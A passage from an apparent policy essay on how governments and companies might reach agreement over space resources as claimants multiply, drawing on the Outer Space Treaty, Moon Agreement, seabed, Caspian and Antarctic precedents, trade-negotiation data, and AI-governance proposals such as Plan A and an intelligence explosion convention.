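Leonard and Libecap, who study water rights in the western United States, argue that a fair assessment of first possession must also count its role in creating property rights and encouraging investment. Lueck and Miceli note that users with the lowest costs can keep making a profit when access is open to all, which gives them a reason to oppose a change to agreed ownership.

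Planetary Resources, an asteroid-mining company, wanted legal title but sought it only from the United States. Weinzierl and Acocella (2017) report in *Planetary Resources Inc., Property Rights, and the Regulation of the Space Economy* that the company considered trying to change the Outer Space Treaty but judged that route the least certain. Instead, it drafted a bill for Congress, partly to reassure investors.

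Under the draft, judges would have considered who had been "first in time" to begin work related to recovering resources. Deep Space Industries, a competitor of Planetary Resources, objected that Planetary Resources could scan asteroids from Earth orbit and then claim to have started first on all of them. Planetary Resources denied that it would do this, and Congress left the phrase out of the 2015 law. Planetary Resources had wanted secure ownership, but also a rule that its rival thought would favour Planetary Resources' technology.

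Interlune is selling lunar material without waiting for an international agreement. Arena Magazine's *An American Moon Economy?* reports that the US Department of Energy ordered three litres of lunar helium-3 from the company in May 2025, for delivery in 2029. Reason (2026) reports that Interlune has also signed a helium-3 contract with the US Air Force and helped build a prototype excavator designed to take in 100 tonnes of lunar soil an hour.

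American law may be enough for small sales to the American government. A company with billions of dollars of machinery at one site would also need other governments to leave the site alone. Clayton Swope of the Center for Strategic and International Studies told Payload that operating at scale without property rights is a big open question. So companies will probably want an international agreement more as their investments grow, unless they expect to be too far ahead for anyone to interfere.

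The American government is encouraging companies to develop space. Salter's *How do we settle the final frontier?* (2026) reports that on 3 November 2026 the White House declared the solar system open to development, use and permanent presence by American citizens. Open Lunar Foundation's *The Moon* warns that whoever arrives first could set the rules for everyone else, and calls for agreement before anyone draws the first perimeter. A company that expects to arrive first has less reason to agree, because it could set those rules itself.

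### Who can organise the deal

In the contest with fifty rivals, a deal would save 98 points, but fifty separate negotiating efforts at 5 points each would cost 250. Suppose that having one government draft the text, collect objections and check compliance cuts the cost to 1 point per party. That government could bear the full 50-point cost itself and still gain. If it also gave each of the other 49 parties half a point, each would have more than ten times what the contest would leave it, and the organiser would keep about 25 points after costs.

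However, the other parties might prefer to stay out. Suppose nine of ten rivals unite. The contest then has two sides, which spend 25 points each and are equally likely to win. The outsider ends up with 25 points on average, compared with 10 from an equal split among all ten, while the nine members average less than 3 each. With three parties, signing is better because each party gets 33 points if all three sign, but only 25 if it stays out while the other two unite. With five or more, each party would rather let the others sign without it.

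A larger surplus helps only if one party or a small group can organise the bargain by bearing much of the cost of negotiating and making it unprofitable for others to stay out. Slow AI progress could make such an organiser harder to find, because the leading party would probably have a smaller share of everyone's combined capacity.

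## What happened in earlier bargains over shared resources

Adding parties makes a deal harder to reach but can also make it worth more, and theory alone isn't enough to tell which effect is larger. Governments have bargained over shared resources in groups of very different sizes. The table lists five agreements from four of these bargains, starting with the smallest group.

| Agreement | States involved | Time taken | What they agreed | What they left open |
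|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caspian convention, 2018 | 5 | 27 years from the Soviet collapse | Coastal and fishing zones; no outside armed forces | Seabed boundaries |
| Antarctic Treaty, 1959 | 12 | 19 months | A freeze on territorial claims; peaceful use and free research | Minerals |
| Outer Space Treaty, 1967 | 28 in COPUOS | 6 months from the first full drafts | Free use; no national appropriation | Whether extraction counts as appropriation |
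| Moon Agreement, 1979 | 47 in COPUOS | 7 years | Lunar resources as a common heritage | The rules for mining |
| Law of the Sea Convention, 1982 | About 160 | 9 years | An international body to license seabed mining | Detailed rules for mining |

The smallest group took the longest, so the number of parties can't be the whole explanation.

### Space treaties and the turn to non-binding texts

The UN's Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space (COPUOS) became permanent in 1959 with 24 members and has decided by consensus since March 1962. It produced five treaties, in 1967, 1968, 1972, 1975 and 1979, according to *Introduction to the Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space* (2025), a briefing by UNOOSA, the UN office that is its secretariat. It has produced no treaties since 1979.

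The committee grew while it was making treaties. It had 28 members when it drafted the Outer Space Treaty, 37 from the end of 1973 and 47 from the end of 1977, according to the Space Studies Institute's *SPS International Agreements*. By 2026 it had 110. At first sight, the committee seems to have stopped making treaties because it became too large.

The Outer Space Treaty was negotiated quickly mainly because the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted it. Each submitted a draft in June 1966, and the UN General Assembly endorsed an agreed text that December. Each wanted to keep the other from claiming the Moon or putting nuclear weapons in orbit, and neither could be sure of landing people on the Moon first. The other 26 members of the UN committee on outer space had little power to stop them and few reasons to try.

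Sandler (2025), in *Governing Outer Space*, says that only three states had launched satellites when governments designed the early treaties. That was true in 1967, but by 1975, when the fourth treaty opened for signature, six states had launched satellites on their own rockets. This suggests that the addition of a few states with launch capability did not by itself prevent agreement.

The 1979 Moon Agreement comes closest to a treaty on space resources. It calls the Moon and its natural resources the common heritage of mankind, and its parties promise to set up an international regime for mining when it is about to become feasible. One aim of that regime would be to share the benefits fairly, with special regard for developing countries and those that helped explore the Moon. Negotiators spent seven years on the agreement but left for later how large each share should be and who would run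 the regime.

All 47 members of COPUOS accepted the text, and the General Assembly adopted it without a vote, but few states went on to join it. The agreement took effect only in 1984, when a fifth state ratified it, and the United Nations' *Agreement Governing the Activities of States on the Moon* lists just 17 parties. Sandler points out that none of them is a major space power. India and France signed but never ratified, and Saudi Arabia's withdrawal took effect in January 2024, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Agreement governing the activities of States on the moon*.

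*Star Wars* (2025), an essay from Common Wealth, a British think tank that wants space to remain a commons, argues that American lobbying kept the United States out of the agreement and that other space powers then refused as well. The lobbying came from the L5 Society, a group of space enthusiasts and entrepreneurs. This argument doesn't explain the Soviet Union's refusal very well, since Soviet diplomats had resisted the idea of a common heritage during the negotiations. Both superpowers expected to be able to reach the Moon's resources, and neither had much to gain from sharing them.

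The 19 states that joined in 1973 and 1977 probably strengthened an existing demand for terms that the superpowers disliked. Most of them were developing countries, and several lay on the equator and had claims to the geostationary orbit. Argentina, a member from the start, had already proposed in 1970 that lunar resources be treated as a common heritage.

The years after 1979 also count against an explanation based only on the number of members. COPUOS grew slowly between 1980 and 1994, from 53 members to 61, yet it made no treaty in that time either.

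The United Nations turned from treaties to non-binding texts on space. UNOOSA's list includes principles on television broadcasting by satellite (1982), remote sensing (1986) and nuclear power in space (1992), and guidelines on debris (2007) and on keeping space usable in the long term (2019). Even these did not always win consensus. The General Assembly adopted the broadcasting principles by 107 votes to 13, with the United States voting against.

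The 2019 guidelines took about nine years. Officials from several space agencies told Sandler that they weigh the costs and benefits when deciding whether to follow them. Governments may accept such guidelines more readily because they can ignore them later, but this also makes the guidelines less useful to a company that wants to know whether others will respect its mine.

The draft principles on space resources belong to the same tradition. The working group's five-year plan runs from 2023 to 2027. In 2025 its members still disagreed about what "space resources" means, how to share benefits, what role private companies should have and how to license them, according to Open Lunar Foundation's *UNCOPUOS Legal Subcommittee 2025 Updates* (2025). Ünüvar reports that the group planned to meet six times on the September 2026 draft before the April 2027 session, where it could try to finish the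 principles. If it does finish then, it will have taken six years since COPUOS created the group.

In April 2026 the American delegation told the Legal Subcommittee that the existing framework is effective and that no further binding agreements are needed on fundamental issues, as recorded in the United Nations' *Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space, Legal Subcommittee, 65th session*. While the United States holds that position, COPUOS could still fail to produce a treaty even if it had only ten members.

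Martinez (2026) writes in *COPUOS at a turning point* that growth in membership has made the committee more legitimate but has slowed its decisions and weakened its agreements. At its June 2026 session, which 84 states attended, the committee could not adopt its report, so it ended without an agreed agenda for 2027. Martinez also blames tension between the major space powers and a UN funding shortage that cut the session from eight days to seven.

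The interests of the United States and the Soviet Union best explain why treaties came quickly in the 1960s and why the Moon Agreement failed. The growth in membership since then helps explain why ordinary business has become so slow. If the major space powers wanted a binding treaty on resources today, they would still have to get it past more than a hundred other governments or negotiate it elsewhere.

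### The deep seabed

At the same session in April 2026, Greece suggested that the working group could draw on the rules for the international seabed and Antarctica. The seabed rules are the most ambitious attempt so far to allocate a resource among all states.

The deep ocean floor holds potato-sized nodules containing nickel, cobalt, copper and manganese. In the early 1970s many governments expected companies to start collecting them soon. The Third UN Conference on the Law of the Sea ran from December 1973 to December 1982, with about 160 states taking part. Delegates sought consensus but could vote as a last resort. The United States asked for a vote in April 1982, and the convention passed by 130 to 4 with 17 abstentions. The United States voted against it, and Britain, West Germany and the Soviet Union abstained.

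The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea created the International Seabed Authority to license mining beyond national waters. An industrial applicant had to propose an area large enough for two mines of equal estimated value, and the Authority would keep one half for developing countries or for its own mining company. The convention also limited production and required miners to share technology. The Reagan administration rejected those terms and also objected that the United States had no guaranteed seat on the Authority's council.

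A majority of states adopted the treaty but could not make it work, because almost all of the first 60 to ratify it were developing countries without the technology to mine or the money to run the Authority. Meanwhile, the United States and seven allies agreed among themselves in 1984 not to license overlapping mine sites.

The UN Secretary-General began informal talks on a revision in 1990, at first with about 30 states. In July 1994 the General Assembly adopted the result by 121 votes to none. The revision dropped the production limits and the compulsory transfer of technology, and it guaranteed the United States a council seat if it joined. Most industrial countries then joined. The United States signed the revision, but the Senate has never voted on it.

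It took 21 years to find terms that most industrial states would accept. Two outside changes made agreement easier. Metal prices had fallen, so seabed mining looked distant and states gave up less by making concessions. The Cold War had also ended, and many developing countries had lost interest in a planned world economy for minerals.

Low stakes also gave governments little reason to finish the rules for commercial mining. The Authority has signed about 30 exploration contracts since 2001 but still has no such rules. Its 36-member council must adopt them by consensus. In 2021 Nauru, which sponsors a mining company, invoked a clause that gave the council two years to complete them. The council missed that deadline and then a target of 2025. Around 40 states now want a ban or a pause, mostly because mining could harm life on the seabed.

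The United States can also license seabed mining in international waters itself, under a 1980 law. Under that law, it claims no sovereignty over the seabed and treats mining as one of the freedoms of the high seas. American law now takes a similar approach to mining in space. In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up licences under the 1980 law. Days later The Metals Company, a Canadian firm whose subsidiaries also hold exploration contracts from the Authority, applied through its American subsidiary.

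The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the American agency in charge, has since certified the company's exploration application, a step before a licence. Conservation groups sued on 30 September 2026, arguing that NOAA had withheld documents from public review, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026). On 9 November the company said it expected NOAA to decide by mid-December on both an exploration licence and a commercial mining permit, according to Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026).

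A second company, Deep Sea Minerals Corp., cleared an early stage of the process in June, according to Schuler (2026) in *NOAA Advances Deep Sea Minerals Application in Latest U.S. Seabed Mining Move*. The American government has also awarded its first leases for seabed mineral exploration, covering 31.5 million acres, for a bid of $6 million. These leases don't challenge the international rules because they are in federal waters, as Tomassoni (2026) explains in *Trump Administration Awards First-Ever Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Leases*.

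For most of the period, the talks were ahead of the technology, and the 1982 conference finished its work long before anyone needed it. Companies raised hundreds of tonnes of nodules in trials in the late 1970s, but nobody has mined them commercially in the nearly fifty years since.

Delay made the American exit more attractive but did not create it. The United States had passed its own law two years before the convention existed, and it never became a party to the convention. The Metals Company had spent years working within the Authority's system, but said in March 2025 that it was turning to American law because the Authority had not finished its rules. If the rules had been in place by 2023, the company might well have applied to the Authority instead, although it could also have disliked the royalties or the environmental conditions.

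The exit may be worth less than it seems. The roughly 170 parties to the convention may not recognise rights to seabed minerals that a company acquires outside it. A miner with only an American permit could have trouble processing or selling its metal in those countries. Lunar ice would be different, because a company would use most of it in space and would not need to bring it through customs.

Early agreement also has a drawback, because negotiators can't write rules for what they don't know about. *Resource Extraction in Outer Space* cites Charlotte Verdon, a judicial fellow at the International Court of Justice, who says the seabed rules covered only minerals because scientists did not yet know that some deep-sea life lives on chemicals instead of sunlight. Scientists had in fact found such life in 1977, halfway through the conference, but too late for anyone to see its commercial value.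 A separate agreement to cover it followed only in 2023. A treaty on lunar ice could miss something equally important.

### The Caspian Sea

The Caspian Sea is the closest precedent for a growing number of claimants to a single resource. Only the Soviet Union and Iran bordered it until 1991, when the Soviet Union's breakup left five coastal states: Azerbaijan, Iran, Kazakhstan, Russia and Turkmenistan.

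The two original states had never divided the seabed. Their treaties of 1921 and 1940 dealt with shipping and fishing, and each state drilled near its own coast without interference from the other. Once there were five claimants, they needed to divide the seabed, partly because Western oil companies were now offering to invest billions of dollars in the region.

Dividing the Caspian seabed along lines halfway between the coasts would give Iran about 13% or less, while an equal split would give it 20%. Kazakhstan, which has the longest coast, would get more than a quarter under the halfway rule. At first Russia joined Iran in arguing that all five coastal countries should own the middle of the sea together, which would have given each of them a say over the others' oil.

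The five governments set up a working group in 1996. It met about fifty times before their presidents signed a convention in Aktau, Kazakhstan, in August 2018. The convention gives each state 15 nautical miles of territorial water and another 10 miles for fishing, and it bars the armed forces of all other countries. It leaves seabed boundaries to agreements between neighbours. The convention takes effect only once all five states ratify it, and seven years after the signing Iran still had not.

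The northern Caspian states had not waited for all five coastal states to agree. Russia changed its position and agreed in 1998 to divide the northern seabed with Kazakhstan while keeping the water above in common use. Kazakhstan and Azerbaijan reached a similar agreement in 2001, and Russia and Azerbaijan did so in 2002. By 2003 these three countries had divided about 64% of the seabed. Russia and Kazakhstan also agreed to jointly develop oil fields that crossed their dividing line.

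Only seven of the ten pairs of Caspian coastal states share a seabed boundary. Kazakhstan and Turkmenistan settled theirs in 2014, bringing the number settled to four. The three unsettled boundaries are between Iran and Azerbaijan, Iran and Turkmenistan, and Azerbaijan and Turkmenistan.

The number of claimants doesn't fully explain why some boundaries were hard to settle. That last boundary needed only two states to agree, but both claimed an oil field near the middle of the sea. They argued over it for some thirty years before agreeing in 2021 to develop it together. Azerbaijan and Iran also dispute a field. In July 2001 an Iranian warship ordered survey vessels working for BP to leave it, and BP suspended exploration there. Boundaries were easiest to settle where neighbours favoured the halfway line and could share the few fields that crossed it.

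Going from two claimants to five made it much slower to reach a single agreement for the whole sea, but it did less harm to the use of the resource. Azerbaijan signed a large contract with foreign oil companies in 1994, 24 years before the convention, and Kazakhstan developed a giant field in its own part of the sea. The projects that stayed idle were mainly the disputed fields and a planned pipeline across the sea.

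Operators of neighboring lunar craters might also be able to settle terms in pairs, without an agreement covering the rest of the Moon. Pairwise deals would not work for a swarm of solar collectors, because each collector can shade others far away. The Caspian newcomers also differed from the ones that slow AI progress would bring. They arrived all at once, and the original two states could not question their right to take part because their coastlines were undisputed.

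### Antarctica

By the 1950s seven states claimed parts of Antarctica: Argentina, Australia, Britain, Chile, France, New Zealand and Norway. The claims of Argentina, Britain and Chile overlapped. The United States and the Soviet Union made no claims and recognised none, but both reserved the right to make their own.

In May 1958 the United States invited the eleven other states with research programmes in Antarctica to negotiate a treaty. Diplomats held about sixty private meetings in Washington before a formal conference, and all twelve states signed on 1 December 1959. The treaty set the continent aside for peaceful purposes, with freedom of research and a right to inspect each other's stations.

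The Antarctic Treaty froze the territorial claims, which was much easier than deciding who owned what. While the treaty is in force, nobody can make a new claim or enlarge an old one, and nothing a state does in Antarctica strengthens or weakens its position. Each claimant could tell its public that it had given up nothing, and the superpowers could say they had not recognised any claim.

The treaty does not mention mining. Nobody knew of a deposit worth exploiting, and the delegates avoided a subject that could have wrecked the talks. Ignorance made it easier to reach an agreement, as it did for companies that agreed to share an oil field before drilling. But the twelve countries postponed the question of how to allocate the minerals instead of using that ignorance to settle it.

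The question of mining in Antarctica came up again after the oil crisis of 1973. Negotiations on a mining convention began in 1982 and ended in Wellington in June 1988. By then 20 states had a vote, because countries that do substantial research in Antarctica can join the original twelve as voting members. The convention would have allowed mining under strict conditions, with a special committee for each area that included the relevant claimant and both superpowers. It could not take effect without the agreement of all the claimants.

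Australia announced in 1989 that it would not sign the convention, and France joined it in calling for a ban. Oil spills helped change the politics. An Argentine supply ship had leaked fuel off the Antarctic Peninsula that January, and the *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska two months later. No state ratified the convention.

Two years later, in October 1991, governments adopted a protocol that bans all mining in Antarctica except for scientific research. The number of states with a vote had risen to 26, yet this larger group agreed on a ban much faster than the smaller group had written rules for mining. With a ban, governments didn't have to agree on shares, royalties or boundaries. A ban also treats everyone alike, so it may have been an obvious answer for governments, as an equal split was for laboratory groups.

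Governments also gave up little by banning mining in Antarctica, because mining under several kilometres of ice would have cost far more than mining almost anywhere else. Even so, the United States insisted on a way to reopen the question. From 2048, any state with a vote can call a conference to review the ban, though lifting it would require wide support and binding rules for mining.

Antarctica gives reason to hope that states can reach a deal over space resources, but less reason to expect the deal to be worth much. A dozen or more states, including Cold War rivals, kept the continent peaceful for over sixty years by never deciding who would get its minerals. A similar freeze on lunar mining would prevent a race, but it would give up most of the surplus if mining turned out to be as valuable as its supporters expect.

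### How much four cases can support

Bargains with more parties did not reliably take longer. Twelve states agreed on the Antarctic Treaty in 19 months, while five states took 27 years to reach agreement on the Caspian Sea. The positions of the states that could use the resource seem to have mattered more. The Outer Space Treaty worked because both space powers wanted it. The Moon Agreement, the original seabed rules and the Antarctic mining convention all failed when a few essential states refused to take part.

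Agreement also seems to be easier when nobody knows who would gain. The quickest agreements came before anyone had found valuable deposits or knew who would reach them first, and the slowest involved oil fields whose locations governments already knew. The seabed only partly fits this pattern, because companies already knew where many of the nodules were and most states still agreed in the end.

Any of these patterns could be a coincidence. Four cases can't separate the effects of the number of parties, knowledge, stakes and great-power rivalry, especially when several changed at once. COPUOS grew while relations between the superpowers worsened and poorer countries demanded a larger share of the world economy. The five agreements are not independent either, because many of the same governments negotiated the Moon Agreement and the seabed rules in the same years and relied on the same idea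 of a common heritage in both.

The cases are also a biased selection, because each one produced a text that people still discuss, while bargains that never reached a conference are easy to overlook. The ability to take the resource did not double every few years in any of these cases, so the seabed negotiators could misjudge the date of the first mine by half a century without much harm.

### Trade negotiations

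In *Why Do Trade Negotiations Take So Long?* (2012), Moser and Rose studied 88 regional trade agreements from 1988 to 2009. They used news reports to find the day governments announced that talks would begin and the day they reached a deal. The average gap was 28 months.

Their model estimates the rate at which unfinished talks conclude. After adjusting for the countries' regions, incomes and openness to trade, they find that this rate is proportional to *n*^(−0.64), where *n* is the number of countries. Doubling the number of countries therefore cuts the rate by about 36% (95% confidence interval roughly 24% to 46%), and going from two countries to ten cuts it by about 64%.

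If the rate stays the same throughout the talks, the average wait rises in proportion to *n*^0.64. Five countries would then need about 1.8 times as long as two. That is a substantial delay, but much too small to explain the 27 years of talks over the Caspian.

Trade talks also concluded about half as fast when the countries came from more than one region. Doubling trade as a share of the economy raised the rate at which talks concluded by about 50%, almost enough to offset the effect of doubling the number of countries. *On the Path to Trade Liberalisation* finds that talks also take longer when governments are less democratic and when an agreement covers more subjects. A space treaty would include countries from every region and with every type of government.

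The effect of the number of countries is less certain than the main estimate suggests. When Moser and Rose control for the involvement of the European Union, the United States and other trade blocs, the exponent falls only to −0.50, but the margin of error nearly triples and the result is no longer statistically significant. Talks with many countries often include a bloc, so it is hard to tell whether the number of countries or the bloc causes the delay.

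The sample also contains only agreements that governments signed, so it can show that larger groups take longer when they succeed but not how often they fail. If larger groups abandon talks more often, the true effect of group size is worse than this estimate.

Global trade talks suggest that bargaining may take longer with more participants. The first round, in 1947, had 23 participants and took six months. The Kennedy Round of the 1960s had 62 and took just over three years, and the Uruguay Round had 123 and took seven and a half years. The Doha Round began in 2001, involved more than 150, and never reached the broad agreement it was meant to produce. Moser and Rose write that the length of the rounds has grown consistently with the number of participants, but their own figures include exceptions. The 1950–51 round had 38 participants and took seven months, while the next two had 26 each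 and took 16 and 22 months. Later rounds also covered far more than tariffs, which may be another reason they took longer.

Evenett (2013), in *The Doha Round Impasse*, analyses the deadlock as a game between two sides, industrial and developing countries, each of which must also get a deal ratified. If two sides are enough to explain why the talks stalled, the 150 or so governments involved may have mattered mainly through their blocs.

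Taken at face value, Moser and Rose's estimate implies that the average wait would quadruple only if the number of parties rose almost ninefold. By that measure, lengthening the window from ten years to forty could make up for a large increase in the number of parties. But countries without a trade deal lose some trade every year, whereas governments without a treaty on space resources still lose almost nothing.

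## Ways to reach agreement among many claimants

Governments can reduce the number of parties negotiating or make it easier for many parties to agree. They can settle the main terms in a small group, set aside a share for later arrivals, have one representative negotiate for several claimants, or use AI to negotiate and check compliance. These methods address different obstacles, and several of them make another obstacle worse.

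### Plan A and the core group

A core group is a few powerful parties that settle terms first and admit others later. Its main advantage is that only those few have to accept the terms, rather than the 110 or more parties to the Outer Space Treaty.

The most detailed recent plan of this kind is *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in July 2026. It describes a course that the project recommends but does not predict. In the scenario, the United States and China delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, from 2030 to 2040.

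Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a contributor to the scenario, explains how the deal works. The two governments take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, track down existing ones, and move them into data centres that each side can inspect. By the plan's own estimate, this would cover at least 98.5% of the chips. The governments then gradually raise a shared limit on AI capability, pausing in the mid-2030s when systems are about as capable as the best human experts. They use those systems to work out how to make superintelligence safe before going further.

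The scenario has countries cap their growth at one doubling a year, which is slow only by comparison. In the earlier illustration, that rate gives a bargaining window of ten years rather than forty. The two powers also have to watch each other's growth. If their economies started at the same size and the American one grew by 150% a year while the Chinese one grew by 100%, the American economy would be about nine times as large as the Chinese one after ten years.

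Other countries join as observers with almost no voting power. They follow the rules in return for data centres on their territory, access to the AI systems and a share of the new wealth. Astral Codex Ten calls their inclusion a nice gesture that the plan doesn't strictly need, because no other country can do much with AI. That is plausible for advanced chips, which come from a handful of factories, but less so for the Moon, where India and Japan have already landed and several more states could follow within ten years.

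The plan also gives reasons not to wait too long. Arms control agreements decay. Russia suspended New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, in 2023, and it expired in 2026. The hidden 1.5% of chips could be used to build a dangerous military AI, though the plan estimates that this would take more than a decade. Chips and algorithms also keep improving, so a small laboratory may eventually be able to train a system that needs a city-sized data centre today, and inspectors could not find every such laboratory. The plan therefore calls for using the pause within a decade or two. A pact on space resources would weaken in a similar way, because as rockets and robots get cheaper, more states and companies could break it.

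Plan A leaves the division of space until last. The subject was moved from the main text to an epilogue and a supplement for fear that officials in Washington would find auctions of galaxies too strange. The supplement warns against dividing space by bargaining power, because people who expect such a division will spend the years of fastest progress competing for power instead of cooperating to reduce the danger from AI.

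Delay could invite that scramble unless the parties agree early on a principle for dividing the resources. The scenario's method for regulating AI is not reassuring, because countries ban whatever most of them think unsafe, "weighted by bargaining clout", a rule quoted in the critical essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*. When the two governments disagree, their leaders bargain, threaten and shout until one gives way. The essay argues that a good agreement should replace this kind of contest with a procedure, especially since Plan A would let each side destroy much of the other's computing power.

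One of the plan's authors replied that the team had debated how much structure to add and would welcome a better proposal. The author also argued that openness about research would improve on the present situation even without a fixed procedure. That may be true of AI safety, where both governments want to avoid the same disaster, but it is less convincing for dividing sunlight, where a larger share for one side leaves less for the other.

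China might also refuse. The essay points out that China already leads in industrial robots, batteries and electricity, and may not expect to fall behind. Friedman adds in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that Chinese leaders could fully understand the risks and still prefer weaker AI that they control. The plan's author concedes that China would have less reason to sign if it caught up, but notes that the United States would then have more reason to want a deal.

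### Who would own what under Plan A

In the epilogue, people receive claims to space resources and may sell them. Critics object that the rich would buy up most of these claims, so the distribution of wealth in the decade when AI took over the economy would last forever. This inequality would affect lifespans as well as luxury. Energy limits how long a mind can keep running, so somebody with a thousand galaxies might live about a thousand times as long as somebody with one.

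The vouchers for state property that Russia gave its citizens in the 1990s are a discouraging precedent. According to Forethought, most people sold them almost at once for trivial sums, and a few insiders ended up with the wealth. A ban on sales would prevent this, but it would also prevent trades that both sides want. The supplement considers a milder rule, a waiting period before anyone may sell. Some readers doubt that the problem would arise, because buyers might not have enough money to buy out more than a small minority. *On Owning Galaxies* is sceptical because it rejects the more basic assumption that today's property rights will survive the arrival of superintelligence.

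Another objection is that a deal giving China a secure share would let its autocratic government rule that share however it likes, perhaps permanently and over far more people than live today. The scenario has universal rules against slavery and torture, but critics reply that torture is hard to define and that the rules do not cover indoctrination.

Enforcing even a short list of rules far from Earth would be difficult. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) develops the Plan A supplement's idea that every probe leaving the Solar System would carry an AI strong enough to enforce a few universal rules on the colony it founds. The essay tentatively opposes this unless there are strong guarantees that the AI would enforce nothing else, and it acknowledges that a shared bug could endanger every colony at once.

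These objections affect the chance of a deal as well as its merits. An autocracy in the core group may use its veto to block any agreement that limits how it treats its own people. A democracy may then have to choose between an agreement without such limits and no agreement. Unequal shares among individuals are easier to correct, since each government could restrict sales by its own citizens without asking the others.

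### A convention with a deadline

In *Idea: the intelligence explosion convention*, MacAskill (2026) proposes a short conference instead of a standing deal between two powers. A panel of experts, guided by technical benchmarks, would announce when AI had begun to accelerate its own development. The United States would commit in advance to pausing its most advanced AI work for one month at that point. Any country that verifiably paused too could send delegates to draft treaties on AI, new weapons, the rights of digital minds and the use of space resources.

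The United States would still make most of the decisions at the convention, and the other participants would mostly observe. MacAskill compares the plan with the founding of the United Nations, whose charter the United States largely wrote, and thinks the plan would not be politically feasible without American control.

The main novelty of MacAskill's proposed one-month conference is its deadline. Governments lose almost nothing by stalling today, but they would lose a lot if they had only a month to agree at a moment of obvious danger. MacAskill also suggests that delegates could extend the conference if they needed more time, but if everybody expected an extension, governments would stall again.

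A month is very little time to negotiate an agreement. Twelve governments took 19 months to negotiate the Antarctic Treaty, which left out minerals. MacAskill expects negotiators to do much of the work beforehand, as they often do before a constitutional convention. Governments that doubt AI will ever accelerate so sharply might concede more in early talks, because they don't expect to have to keep their promises. They would also be the most likely to disown those promises later.

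Negotiating many issues at one conference would let governments trade one for another. A country with no interest in solar collectors could give up its claim to sunlight in return for access to AI. But deals that cover many issues are hard to negotiate well, even between two sides.

MacAskill thinks the proposal suits a takeoff that lasts months or a few years. In a very fast one, the delegates would arrive too late. In a very slow one, he expects ordinary politics to be enough, though he sees little harm in holding the convention anyway. COPUOS's record gives reason to doubt that ordinary politics would settle the use of space resources, however much time there was. The United States would give up little by pausing if its lead is much longer than a month, but a great deal if several competitors are only weeks behind.

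### New space law without a new treaty

Sandler would keep all the parties to the Outer Space Treaty and change what they have to agree on. Sandler proposes a Conference of the Parties, a regular meeting of a treaty's member states, like the one the climate treaty holds every year.

Such a conference makes law mainly by interpretation. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, interpreting a treaty includes taking account of any later agreement between its parties about what it means. In 2025 the International Court of Justice indicated that decisions of the climate conference may count as such agreements. An interpretation doesn't change the treaty's text, so governments don't have to ratify it, and the US Senate would not have to vote on it. COPUOS could in principle do the same, but states treat its texts as voluntary, and it reports to the UN General Assembly, which can only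 make recommendations on such matters.

Sandler would begin with subjects that governments mostly agree on, such as debris, liability for damage and notice of manoeuvres. Harder subjects would follow once the same diplomats and lawyers had worked together for some years. The conference might then declare that extraction is lawful only with due regard for other states' interests, perhaps with some sharing of benefits. It could also define temporary zones around lunar operations without giving anyone control of the territory.

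States could agree on safety zones without settling who gets the ice, so they would not need one grand bargain. Each state would still have a veto, however, because the conference would decide by consensus. Sandler acknowledges that states without a space programme could block decisions for unrelated reasons, and cites the 2009 climate summit in Copenhagen, where a few countries blocked adoption of the text that most leaders wanted.

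Creating the conference could be as hard as any decision it would later make. Sandler's simplest route is an amendment, which takes effect when a majority of parties accept it but binds only those that do. Sandler concludes that decisions by consensus would work only if every party ultimately accepted the amendment. The draft article also bars the conference from adding to states' rights and obligations. That wording may reassure a cautious government, but it would also help one that later wanted to ignore an interpretation it disliked.

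MacAskill's convention could move quickly because one country would run it. Sandler's conference would be slower, but it would have wider legitimacy without a single country in charge. That delay may be worthwhile for a few craters, where any state with a lander can spoil the result, but it is much too long for a resource that one power could take within ten years.

### Leaving room for newcomers

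If a core group divides everything among its own members, every newcomer has a reason to resist the agreement. The group can instead reserve a share for newcomers and include an accession clause in the agreement, which sets the terms for joining.

Intelsat, the organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites, did both. Its interim agreement took effect in August 1964 for 11 countries, according to Via Satellite's *SSPI Timeline* (2010), and others soon joined. The United States started with 61% of the investment and the votes. Later members could take up to 17% of the total between them, with the founders' shares shrinking in proportion. The founders therefore knew from the start how much of their shares they could lose to newcomers, and the American share could fall only to about 50.6% this way.

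Intelsat's first terms were also temporary. *Intelsat Documents and Position Papers, 1967-1969* records that the interim agreement required a report on permanent arrangements by 1 January 1969. Forethought argues that the temporary terms helped persuade other countries to join while American technology was far ahead, since they were not accepting American dominance for good. Negotiators finished a permanent agreement in 1971, when Intelsat had about 80 members, and capped any one member's votes on the governing board at 40%.

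INTELSAT's permanent terms came into force in February 1973. The *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* required acceptance by two-thirds of the states in the interim agreement, and those states had to hold at least two-thirds of the investment quotas. The United States held more than a third of the quotas, so it could block the terms on its own, but no small state could.

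Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) proposes Intelsat as a model for an international project to build advanced AI, and Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* bases its design on it. The model fits space resources less well. An international telephone call by satellite needs a ground station at both ends, so the United States could not sell the service without foreign partners. A country that mines the Moon for its own rockets has less need for partners and less reason to be generous.

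The details of a reserve affect how founders treat newcomers. Suppose the founders set aside 20 of 100 points for newcomers. Five newcomers could have 4 points each, but twenty could have only 1 each, which might not be enough to keep them from mining without permission. If unclaimed points eventually return to the founders, the founders also gain by keeping newcomers out. They would lose that motive if unclaimed points went to a common fund.

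A reserve can also fail because the founders keep the best sites for themselves. The original seabed rules addressed this by requiring applicants to propose two areas and letting the International Seabed Authority choose which one to reserve. An applicant that couldn't predict the choice would gain nothing on average from making one area poorer. The method fails if the applicant knows so much more than the Authority that it can make the poorer area look better, so the Authority needs independent surveys. Inspectors could apply the same rule to lunar ice once they had their own maps.

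### Allocating a little at a time

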